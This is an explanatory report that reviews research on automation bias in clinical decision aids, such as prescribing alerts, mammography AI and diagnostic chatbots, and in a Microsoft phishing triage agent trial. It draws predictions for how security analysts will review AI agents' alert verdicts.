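Analysts in real SOCs face pressure both to escalate alerts and to dismiss them. Interviewees at companies that monitor other organisations said that analysts raise every suspicious alert with the customer because they fear fines or looking incompetent. Alahmadi and colleagues note that some SOCs judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which rewards quick dismissals. Alert fatigue may therefore show up as too many escalations in one SOC and too many hasty closures in another. Where analysts escalate to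 be safe, Tier 2 or the customer receives a stream of false alerts that mostly need no action, and has no one further up to pass them to.

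## How clinicians respond when a decision aid is wrong or silent

Clinical researchers usually study automation bias by giving people a decision aid that makes mistakes, then comparing their decisions with those of people who had a correct aid or no aid.

Measuring the harm from wrong advice requires knowing how doctors perform without advice. Suppose they are right about 60% of cases on their own, 80% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice. The gap between correct and wrong advice is 40 points, but 20 of those are the benefit of correct advice and only 20 are harm from wrong advice. Several well-known experiments had no unaided group, so their results can't separate the two.

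### How a cue displaces the clinician's own search

Suppose a doctor prescribes ibuprofen to a patient with a stomach ulcer, and the prescribing software fails to warn against it. The doctor may not open the drug reference, assuming the software has already checked. Or the doctor may notice the ulcer in the patient's history but decide it can't matter much, because the software would have flagged it. Or the doctor may read the whole history without taking in what the ulcer means for the prescription.

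Eye-tracking gives some evidence that people search less when they have a decision aid. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tracked 12 breast-screening radiologists as they read mammograms with and without AI. With AI, they spent more time on the areas it had marked and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. The marks are meant to direct attention, so this is not a mistake in itself, but it makes radiologists less likely to find a cancer that the AI did not mark.

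In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI cut the average time per examination from 21 seconds to 13. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, rose by 28%, but their sensitivity (recall) fell by 7%.

People also discount their own judgement. Lyell and colleagues describe an experiment by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt in which family doctors chose drugs for written cases and then saw a computer's advice. When the advice was wrong, some doctors changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. These doctors had already answered correctly, so a failure to look for information doesn't explain the error.

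Automation bias is hardest to detect when it takes the form researchers call "looking but not seeing". In experiments that Lyell and colleagues cite, some people followed wrong advice even though they had opened all the information they needed to reject it. A SOC's record of which logs an analyst opened would not reveal this error.

### Missing and false alerts in prescribing

Lyell and colleagues asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe medicines for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list contained one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the prescribing software warned about the dangerous medicine. For another three, it gave no warning about that medicine but warned against a safe one. For the remaining three, the students knew they had no warning software.

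The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and instructed them to always check the alerts against a built-in drug reference. Many evidently did not check, or checked and still failed to catch the errors.

| Error | No software | Correct software | Wrong software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

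The false alert and the missing alert misled about the same proportion of students who would otherwise have been right. Students without software caught 50.9% of the dangerous medicines, but only 22.2% when the software failed to flag them, a relative drop of 56%. The false alert reduced correct decisions to prescribe the safe medicine by 61%. It also raised errors by 57 percentage points, compared with 29 for the missing alert, but students without software already missed about half of the dangerous medicines, which left less room for those errors to increase.

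The experiment can't show the effect of silence alone, because every missing alert came with a false alert about another medicine. A student who had dealt with the false alert may have assumed that the list had no other problems. The same could happen in a SOC if an agent's report on a suspicious sign-in drew attention away from a second compromised account.

### Cancers that the software failed to mark

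Studies of mammography give better evidence about how clinicians respond when a decision aid is silent. Older detection software marked areas of a mammogram that might contain cancer, and a human reader decided whether to call the patient back for tests. The software could miss a cancer by placing no marks or by marking only the wrong areas.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 readers 60 sets of mammograms. Thirty sets showed cancer, and the software had missed 20 of those. The readers had used the same software in an earlier trial, where it missed about a third of cancers. The researchers chose the new cases to hide how much worse it performed on them. They told readers to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the software's marks.

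With the software, the readers caught only 52% of the cancers. This surprised the researchers, who suspected that the cases might be difficult, so they recruited 19 other readers to examine the same films without it. These readers caught significantly more cancers, and the difference was greatest for the cancers that the software had missed. Because the researchers added the second group later, they could not assign readers to the groups at random, and differences between the readers may explain some of the result.

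*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing the same people twice. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases and wrongly marked a healthy breast in another 14.

In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), readers' median sensitivity on the 14 cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to between five and six. With AI, their eyes also settled on points in the image slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. The paper attributes the missed cancers to readers searching less. But that 6% drop seems too small to explain the loss of almost half the detections, so some readers probably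 looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

False marks did not mislead these readers, whose specificity on the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked rose from 21% to 39%. One explanation is that experienced readers can check the exact spot the AI marks, but have no such starting point when it marks nothing. However, both results also mean that the readers called back fewer women in the second round. If they had become more reluctant to call anyone back, that would also explain some of the missed cancers.

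*The message matters*, a paper on searches for rare cancers, cites several other experiments in which people missed more cancers when software failed to mark them than when they had no software. The effect therefore doesn't depend on one product or one group of readers.

### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

An AI triage agent usually gives a verdict on an alert, which is closer to a suggested diagnosis than to a mark on an image. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested such suggestions on 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

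| Radiologists | Correct ratings with correct suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These are the most striking figures in the field, but they overstate the harm. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared the results with those of radiologists working without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may also have been hard to rate correctly with or without AI.

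*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is a randomised trial of language-model advice with the same limitation. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT-4o recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

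The physicians who received faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician. Trained physicians who choose to consult an AI can therefore still be misled, though the trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it.

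*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used mistakes the assistant made on its own rather than planted ones. Thirteen family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. The assistant, made by a company that employs one of the researchers, analysed every consultation but showed its suggestions in only about half, chosen at random.

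When the assistant was wrong and doctors could see its suggestion, their first diagnosis matched the error 56.9% of the time. When the suggestion was hidden, their diagnosis still matched it 40.4% of the time, so the same cases evidently misled both the doctors and the software. Measured against that baseline, automation bias could explain at most about 17 percentage points of the matches. The difference was not statistically significant; after adjustment, the 95% confidence interval ran from 3 points lower to 37 points higher when the suggestion was visible.

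The assistant still helped overall. After adjustment, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. They had no access to other reference sources in either condition, which probably made the assistant look more useful than it would be in a clinic.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes clearer evidence of harm. In a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

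Incorrect advice may mislead clinicians whether it comes from a machine or a person. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues that gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. If security analysts behave the same way, they may defer to an agent's verdict much as they would to a note from a senior colleague, but an agent can produce thousands of verdicts a day.

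### Whether experience protects people

Experience made a large difference in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, although the very experienced radiologists still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern and, unlike that experiment, included an unaided comparison. Nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). When AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. It fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among the very experienced. Each of these figures comes from only 30 readings.

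Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 trainee radiologists on written reports of fictional breast scans. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk. This task is more like SOC triage than reading an image is, because SOC analysts also read text alongside a machine's assessment.

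Early-stage trainees recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was correct and 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced trainees, who had completed a placement in breast imaging, scored 90.7% and 89.3%. The groups differed most on cancers that the AI wrongly rated as less likely to be cancer. Early-stage trainees' scores fell from 92% to 48%, while advanced trainees scored 88% with correct estimates and 96% with wrong ones. The wrong estimates differed from the correct ones by at least 33 percentage points, so someone who understood the report could probably see that they didn't fit it.

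Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that wrong advice with a convincing explanation reduced laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, but physicians' accuracy held steady. Resistance to the advice increased with clinical experience.

Experience seems to protect people less when the decision aid is silent. The readers in Taib and colleagues' study had a median of 14 years' experience and handled false marks well, yet they missed many more of the cancers that the AI had not marked. An expert can disagree with a false mark or an implausible risk estimate, but has to keep up a full search of an unmarked image without any sign that one is needed.

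Decision aids may harm the performance of the best readers most. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a trial in which 50 readers examined 180 mammograms both with and without software. The original trial had found no significant average effect. The reanalysis found that software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less discriminating readers on the 45 easier cancers, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating readers on the 15 harder cancers.

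A likely reason is that when the software misses a difficult cancer, it can only mislead readers who would have found that cancer on their own. But the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers identified the six best readers partly from their unaided results. People chosen for unusually good performance tend to do worse the next time, with or without software. The researchers considered this and did not think it had significantly influenced their results.

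### Workload, confidence and the reliability of the aid

There is only weak clinical evidence that people defer more to decision aids when they are busy. Lyell and colleagues interrupted students during some prescribing tasks and gave them more complicated patients in others. Neither change affected how often wrong advice from the software misled them. However, the experiment did not put the students under much pressure, because the complicated cases turned out to be no harder to get right without software, and the screen helped interrupted students resume where they had stopped.

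Cusacovich and colleagues found signs that their assistant improved accuracy less when doctors had recently completed more consultations, but the result was inconclusive, and they did not measure whether doctors followed wrong suggestions. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026), a commentary that presents no new evidence, says that reviews have found more automation bias under time pressure. The evidence here that workload makes people follow wrong advice is weaker than the evidence from the laboratory alarm studies described earlier that it makes them ignore warnings.

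Clinicians' confidence in AI advice matters mainly when it is similar for good and bad advice. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues asked trainees to rate their confidence in each AI estimate from one to five. Advanced trainees gave correct estimates a median rating of five and wrong ones a median of one, while early-stage trainees gave medians of four and three. The advanced group trusted the AI more when it was right, so they were not more sceptical of AI in general.

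AI can also make people more confident without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output and explained any changes. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. These findings link confidence to deference, but neither study manipulated confidence to test whether it affects deference.

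Too little trust also causes errors. In Lyell and colleagues' study, students overrode some correct warnings and prescribed the dangerous medicine. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians must have failed to use much of the correct advice, though the trial did not establish why.

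More reliable aids probably make people less likely to catch the remaining failures. Lyell and colleagues cite research by Bailey and Scerbo in support of this, and the experiments on monitoring and alarms described earlier also support it. But most of those studies were done outside medicine, and none of the main clinical experiments here varied the aid's reliability. The closest clinical evidence is Alberdi and colleagues' study, whose readers had become used to software that performed better. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues accustomed to good AI might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

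### What the experiments say about ordinary practice

In most of these experiments, the aid was wrong far more often than a working system should be. Some also used simulated aids, which let researchers choose the errors, but the results show only how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine.

| Study | Aid | How often the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues | Simulated software | Half of the cases with software |
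| Dratsch and colleagues | Simulated AI | 12 of 40 cases, after ten correct ones |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Risk estimates written for the study | Half of the cases |
| Qazi and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o with planted errors | Three of six cases in one group |
| Alberdi and colleagues | Real software, selected cases | Missed 20 of 30 cancers |
| Taib and colleagues | Commercial AI, selected cases | 28 of 60 cases |
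| Cusacovich and colleagues | Working assistant, difficult cases | 98 of 260 consultations |

The high error rates exaggerate how often people will meet wrong advice, so the overall fall in accuracy would be smaller in practice. But they also give participants more chances to notice that the aid is unreliable. Someone who has seen an aid be right for months may be less likely to question its next error than a participant who has just seen several errors.

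A decision aid can be worth using even if it misleads people badly when it fails. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, students missed 8.3% of dangerous medicines when the software was correct, 77.8% when it was wrong and 49.1% when they had no software. If those rates held, the software would reduce misses overall as long as it was wrong in fewer than about 59% of cases. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 colonoscopy patients in which real-time AI raised the share of patients found to have precancerous growths from 40.4% to 54.8%.

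There is some evidence of automation bias in real care, however. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of heart traces that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, a much better result than in most of the simulations, but 10% of all cases led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent blood clots.

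### Four predictions for SOCs

The clinical findings lead to four predictions that researchers could test with past alerts whose causes are known. Analysts would judge the same alerts with the agent's verdict randomly shown or hidden. Hiding some verdicts is necessary because people and machines can make the same mistake independently, as Cusacovich and colleagues' results show.

1. Analysts will miss more attacks when the agent labels them benign or raises no concern than when they judge the same alerts alone. Researchers should test silence and a written "benign" verdict separately. The mammography studies mostly concern silence, and a written verdict might be more persuasive or might give analysts something to dispute. The prediction fails if analysts catch as many attacks with the wrong verdict as without it.

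2. Experience will reduce this effect without removing it. The useful kind may be knowledge of the organisation's own network rather than years in security, just as the advanced trainees had specific training in breast imaging. A test should therefore record both. It should also measure how many attacks each group catches unaided, because novices who would have missed an attack anyway can't show any harm from a wrong verdict.

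3. Analysts will defer more when a verdict is harder to check. Liu and colleagues report this pattern in earlier research, although Lyell and colleagues found no effect from making cases more complicated. Researchers could put the same decisive log entry in the alert for some analysts and in a separate system for others. If the prediction is right, a wrong verdict will cause a greater loss of catches in the second group, beyond any difference between the groups when the verdict is hidden.

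4. More reliable agents will miss fewer attacks, but analysts will catch a smaller share of those misses. Suppose one agent misses 10% of attacks and analysts catch half of these, so 5% get through. A better agent misses only 4%, but analysts trust it more and catch just a tenth of its misses, so 3.6% get through. The agent's misses have fallen by 60%, but the attacks that escape everyone have fallen by only 28%.

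The fourth prediction is the hardest to test. In the example used earlier, one in 212 dismissed alerts was an attack, so an analyst would have to review about 10,600 dismissals to see 50 attacks. Adding more attacks would save time but would also make the agent visibly less reliable, and the test needs to control how reliable the agent appears. Researchers could instead let each analyst work with a reliable agent for several weeks and then insert a single miss. This would preserve the analysts' trust until the test, but it would need many analysts because each would provide only one result.

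## Alerts the agent ranks low or dismisses

The first prediction, that analysts will miss more attacks when the agent labels them benign, already has one good test. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested an agent Microsoft sells for checking emails that employees report as suspicious. A large company can receive hundreds or thousands of these reports a week, and most turn out to be harmless.

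### How the trial worked

Bono, who works at Microsoft, recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside the company and randomly assigned them to three groups. The 52 in the control group judged 25 emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. The 56 in the "aware" group saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a file giving its reasons. The 59 in the "blind" group saw no verdicts and didn't know an agent was involved. Their emails came in the same order as the aware group's, with the ones the agent had labelled malicious first.

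The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless, and the agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create mistakes to study. To create a miss, Bono changed a malicious email's verdict to benign and attached an explanation that the agent had written for a similar harmless email. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 got the explanation written for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Bono created wrong "malicious" verdicts in a similar way.

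Each analyst's queue contained one planted miss (a malicious email with a "benign" verdict) and one harmless email with a planted "malicious" verdict. The agent's other 23 verdicts were correct, four of them "malicious" and 19 "benign", so it was right on 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "benign" ones. Bono gave the aware group these two figures and described them as the agent's accuracy on a very large sample.

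For each email, analysts had a folder containing screenshots, the text, a list of links and safe copies of any attachments. They classified the email as malicious or harmless and could not change their answer. They earned four points for correctly classifying a malicious email and one for a harmless email. Their pay depended on how they ranked against the others on accuracy and speed combined, and ranged from $35 for an honest attempt outside the top 30% to $85 for the top 10%.

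### What happened when the agent was wrong

The table shows how often the aware and control groups misjudged each kind of email. The control group never saw the verdicts, so its results show how hard the emails were to judge without help.

| Agent's verdict | Was the verdict right? | Aware group's errors | Control group's errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Yes | 12% | 18% | 0.367 |
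| Malicious | No (planted) | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Benign | Yes | 14% | 35% | 0.009 |
| Benign | No (planted) | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

When analysts saw a wrong "benign" verdict on a malicious email, 46% of them missed the email (about 26 of 56), compared with 17% of the control group (about 9 of 52). Each analyst had only one such planted email. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 46 percentage points, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

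A wrong "malicious" verdict had no clear effect. The aware group called 54% of those harmless emails malicious, compared with 48% for the control group. The true difference could plausibly range from about 13 percentage points fewer errors in the aware group to 25 points more, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

Bono concludes that analysts "do not simply 'rubber stamp' agent verdicts". The evidence concerns only "malicious" verdicts, as the abstract makes clear. The aware group was no more likely than the control group to confirm these verdicts, whether the verdicts were correct or not, and it spent longer on malicious emails. In the same table, analysts agreed with the agent's "benign" verdicts much more often than they would have unprompted.

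The aware group also agreed with the agent more often when it was right. Of the harmless emails that the agent correctly called benign, the control group wrongly flagged 35% and the aware group 14%. So seeing a "benign" verdict made analysts less willing to call an email malicious, whether or not it was, but had much less effect on their ability to tell malicious emails from harmless ones. A standard measure of that ability is *d′*, which is zero for someone who is guessing. The error rates on emails that the agent called benign give a *d′* of about 1.3 for the control group and 1.2 for the aware group.

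Taib and colleagues' mammogram readers showed the same pattern, and the reason may again be that a positive finding is easier to check than an all-clear. In an example from the trial, the agent's explanation for a fake DocuSign notification cited a link to an illegitimate domain, which an analyst can inspect. Its explanation for a harmless newsletter mostly listed things it had not found, such as suspicious requests or attachments, and an analyst would have to repeat the whole search to check that. But the aware group had also heard that "benign" verdicts were more accurate, so they had a reason to defer to those more. The next section covers whether they deferred too much.

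On average, the aware group spent longer than the control group on each malicious email (2.8 minutes compared with 1.9) and less time on each harmless one (1.8 compared with 2.4). Only the difference for malicious emails was statistically significant. The paper labels these times as seconds, but they appear to be minutes, because five malicious emails at 2.8 and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 add up to 50, close to the 50.5 given for the full set. The control group's times are also consistent with its total.

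### Queue order and the agent's verdict

The aware group had the order of the queue, the verdicts and the explanations. The blind group had only the order, so comparing the two groups shows how much the verdicts and explanations added.

Bono makes this comparison for productivity, measured as the number of malicious emails an analyst correctly identifies per minute. The calculation assumes a resolve-benign policy, under which analysts open only the emails the agent classifies as malicious. On the original emails, where the agent made no mistakes, analysts with the agent identified 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. The blind group's results account for 83% of that gain, and knowing about the agent and its verdicts accounts for the other 17%.

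Nearly all of the 83% must come from leaving emails unread, although Bono attributes it to the agent's ability to prioritise the queue. About 12% of the reported emails were malicious. If every email the agent flags is malicious, an analyst who opens only those will find about eight times as many malicious emails per email opened as one who opens everything. Reordering alone saved little time, since the aware group took 11% less time than the control group to work through all 25 emails, and that difference was not statistically significant.

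Comparing errors would be more useful, but the paper does not report how often the blind group missed the planted "benign" emails. The aware and control groups differed in the order of their emails as well as in the verdict. The aware group always met the planted miss among the last 20 emails, where it was the only malicious one, while the control group met it at a random point in a queue where one email in five was malicious. People overlook rare targets more often, so the order could account for some of the 29-point difference. It would explain nearly all of the difference if the blind group had also missed about 46%, whereas a miss rate of about 17% would point to the verdict and explanation.

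Analysts soon learn that the bottom of a ranked queue contains few real threats, and they may read it less carefully even when the alerts have no "benign" label. A SOC that reorders its queue without displaying verdicts would therefore need to know whether the label or the ranking makes analysts less careful.

### The case for closing dismissed alerts without review

The product normally follows the resolve-benign policy. According to Microsoft, the agent resolves alerts it labels as false positives and leaves malicious ones open for an analyst. It writes an explanation in both cases, but by the time an analyst can look up the reasons for a dismissal, the alert has left the list of open work. Microsoft reports that in most organisations more than 90% of reported emails are false positives, so the agent closes most of what it receives.

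Bono argues that the policy saves time and gives up little protection, because analysts tend to agree with the agent's "benign" verdicts even when they review the emails.

The second argument is weaker than it looks, because the aware group still caught 54% of the planted misses, whereas analysts would catch none under a resolve-benign policy. Suppose 100 malicious emails arrive and the agent flags 80 of them. At the trial's rates, analysts would confirm about 70 of those, and the policy would close the 20 that the agent missed. If analysts reviewed those 20, they would catch about 11 more, for a total of 81, compared with 79 at the rate of the control group, which had no agent.

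Bono also reports how the policy affects accuracy under two assumptions about the agent. The table gives the paper's averages. The F1 score combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

| Measure | Control group | Policy with a perfect agent | Policy with 80% precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| F1 score | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

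The paper's headline figures, a 77% improvement in accuracy and 6.5 times the productivity, come from the perfect agent. But Bono says that 80% precision and recall is close to what Microsoft measures internally on large samples, so the right-hand column is the better guide. There, precision is double the control group's and productivity is about five times as high, but average recall is nine percentage points lower, or four after adjusting for the analysts' experience. Bono treats the adjusted difference as no loss of protection because it is not statistically significant.

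The trial was too small to support that conclusion. It was meant to test whether recall would stay close to that of manual work, for example within three percentage points. The reported p-value of 0.497 implies that the adjusted difference could plausibly range from about 16 points worse to 8 points better.

The argument based on time is much stronger. If an agent with 80% precision and recall triaged 1,000 reported emails, 119 of them malicious, it would dismiss 881, including about 24 malicious ones. Analysts would need about 26 hours to review all 881 at 1.8 minutes each. At the trial's rates, they would catch 13 of the 24 malicious emails, or one for every two hours of work, and wrongly flag about 120 harmless ones.

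Reviewing dismissed alerts becomes less worthwhile as missed attacks become rarer. In the example earlier in this report, one dismissed alert in 212 was an attack. At the same speed and catch rate, an analyst would need about 12 hours to find each attack, and probably longer because the catch rate would likely be lower. An organisation could reasonably decide that this time is better spent elsewhere, or that one undetected intruder would cost far more than the analyst's time, but it shouldn't assume that reviewing would have caught nothing.

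The policy now applies beyond email, because Microsoft has extended the product, in preview, to some cloud and identity alerts and renamed it the Security Alert Triage Agent. One of the new alert types is for an account compromised after a password spray, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. Analysts can teach the agent by correcting its verdicts, but so far only for email alerts. Bono's results don't show how well analysts or the agent would do on cloud and identity alerts, where the share of real attacks and the harm from missing one may be very different.

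### Limits of the trial

The planted misses were emails that the agent had recognised as malicious, so they were probably easier than the ones it really misses. People and software often find the same cases hard, as the family doctors in Cusacovich and colleagues' study did. With genuine misses, the control group would probably have caught fewer than 83%, leaving fewer correct detections for a wrong verdict to reverse. But the agent's explanation for a genuine miss would describe the actual email, so it might be more convincing than one borrowed from another email.

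The analysts worked with the agent for less than an hour and knew its accuracy only because the researchers had told them. They also had all their evidence in one folder and needed only about two minutes per email. Analysts who have worked with an agent for months, on alerts that take much longer to check, may defer to it more.

Analysts with less than a year's experience had recall 8 to 9 percentage points higher than the others. Bono suggests that junior analysts handle more reported email in their daily work. That would fit the earlier evidence that practice at the task matters more than years in the job. However, the paper does not report whether inexperienced analysts were more or less likely to follow a wrong verdict.

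Microsoft also ran the trial on its own product. The paper uses the effect of wrong "benign" verdicts to argue for a feature the product already has, so publishing that result was not clearly against Microsoft's interest. An independent trial that reported the blind group's errors and used real misses by the agent would answer many of the questions this one leaves open.

### X-rays that AI leaves lower on the list

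Radiologists work through a list of scans much as analysts work through a queue of alerts, and hospitals have tried using AI to put urgent scans first. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review of 38 studies in which software that reordered the list cut the time to a report by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for software that only displayed a notification.

Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated the workflow of a university hospital and warned that X-rays the AI wrongly called normal would go to the end of the list and wait dangerously long for a report. Six years later, the radiology workflow review still lists this as an open question.

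The largest recent trial found little benefit from ranking, and its overall waiting times showed no sign of that harm. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) covers 93,326 chest X-rays that general practitioners requested at five NHS trusts in England. AI examined every X-ray, and the person writing the report could always see its findings. On randomly chosen days, it also alerted staff to abnormal X-rays so that they could report those first.

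The median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34 with prioritisation. The slowest quarter of reports took 93 hours or more with prioritisation and 99 hours or more without it, so the X-rays at the back of the list did not wait noticeably longer. But patients did not get faster care. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, which is not a significant difference. Woznitza and colleagues think the reports probably still came too late to change what happened next, partly because hospitals had limited capacity to report immediately and arrange further tests. A SOC could have the same problem if its agent ranks alerts within seconds but Tier 2 analysts can't look at them until the next day.

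The trial also gives some idea of what human review adds when the AI finds nothing, because people read every X-ray. The table covers the 558 patients later diagnosed with lung cancer.

| AI result | Human report | Patients | Median time from X-ray to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 days |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

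The AI called 55 of these patients' X-rays normal, but human readers reported something abnormal in 22 of them. These 22 cases make up 4% of the cancers. The 22 patients were typically diagnosed within 50 days, while the 33 whose X-rays both the AI and the human readers called normal typically waited almost six months. If the hospitals had closed X-rays unread whenever the AI called them normal, the 22 would probably have waited longer too.

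These figures can't show whether the AI's "normal" result made people less careful. Some of the 33 cancers may have been invisible on the X-ray, and people also missed or dismissed 53 cancers that the AI had correctly flagged as abnormal.

The comparison with SOCs is also limited. A hospital eventually reports every X-ray, so a low rank only delays the report, but a SOC may never investigate an alert that its agent ranks low.

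### Mammograms that AI calls normal

Breast screening has gone further than chest X-rays in reducing the attention that low-risk cases receive. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial, for 105,915 women. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, AI sent the riskiest examinations to two radiologists and the rest to one, and it also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

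The researchers measured what screening had missed by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result met the trial's test for showing that AI was not substantially worse. Sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

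MASAI is the best evidence that people can safely give less attention to cases that a machine ranks low. However, a radiologist still read every low-risk mammogram, so the trial supports halving human review of those cases but provides little evidence about removing it. The overall results also don't show whether radiologists read the low-risk mammograms less carefully, because better detection in other mammograms could have hidden the effect.

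*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the question. This German study followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. The AI tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. Radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use viewing software that showed the AI's results. An examination was placed in the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists had used that software.

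Radiologists who used the software read tagged examinations in a median of 16 seconds and those where the AI gave no opinion in 30 seconds, but the tagged examinations may have been easier to read. The numbers of cancers found are more informative because the AI had also assessed the control group's examinations.

| Examinations tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
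| Discussed by a panel of radiologists | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Woman called back for tests | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers per 1,000 examinations | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists in the AI group found cancer at little more than half the control group's rate, which is what automation bias would produce. But they sent just as large a share of tagged examinations to the panel and called back slightly more women, so they don't seem to have been dismissing these cases without proper review. Both groups also had few cancers, and assignment to them was not random. Some radiologists could see the "normal" tag in their worklist before choosing the software, and they used the AI viewer for tagged examinations and a different one for the rest.

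Eisemann and colleagues suggest that labelling examinations as normal "may exploit automation bias" and so reduce unnecessary callbacks, though there is no such reduction in the uncorrected figures for tagged examinations. Deference could still help in a SOC, as it did in Microsoft's trial, where correct "benign" verdicts stopped analysts from flagging many harmless emails.

The researchers then modelled screening in which no radiologist read the tagged examinations, the equivalent of a resolve-benign policy. This would have removed more than half of the reading, and the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything. The tagged examinations included 20 cancers, about one in 7,700. Reading an examination took an average of 39 seconds, so a radiologist would need to read for about 84 hours, on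 average, to find one of these cancers.

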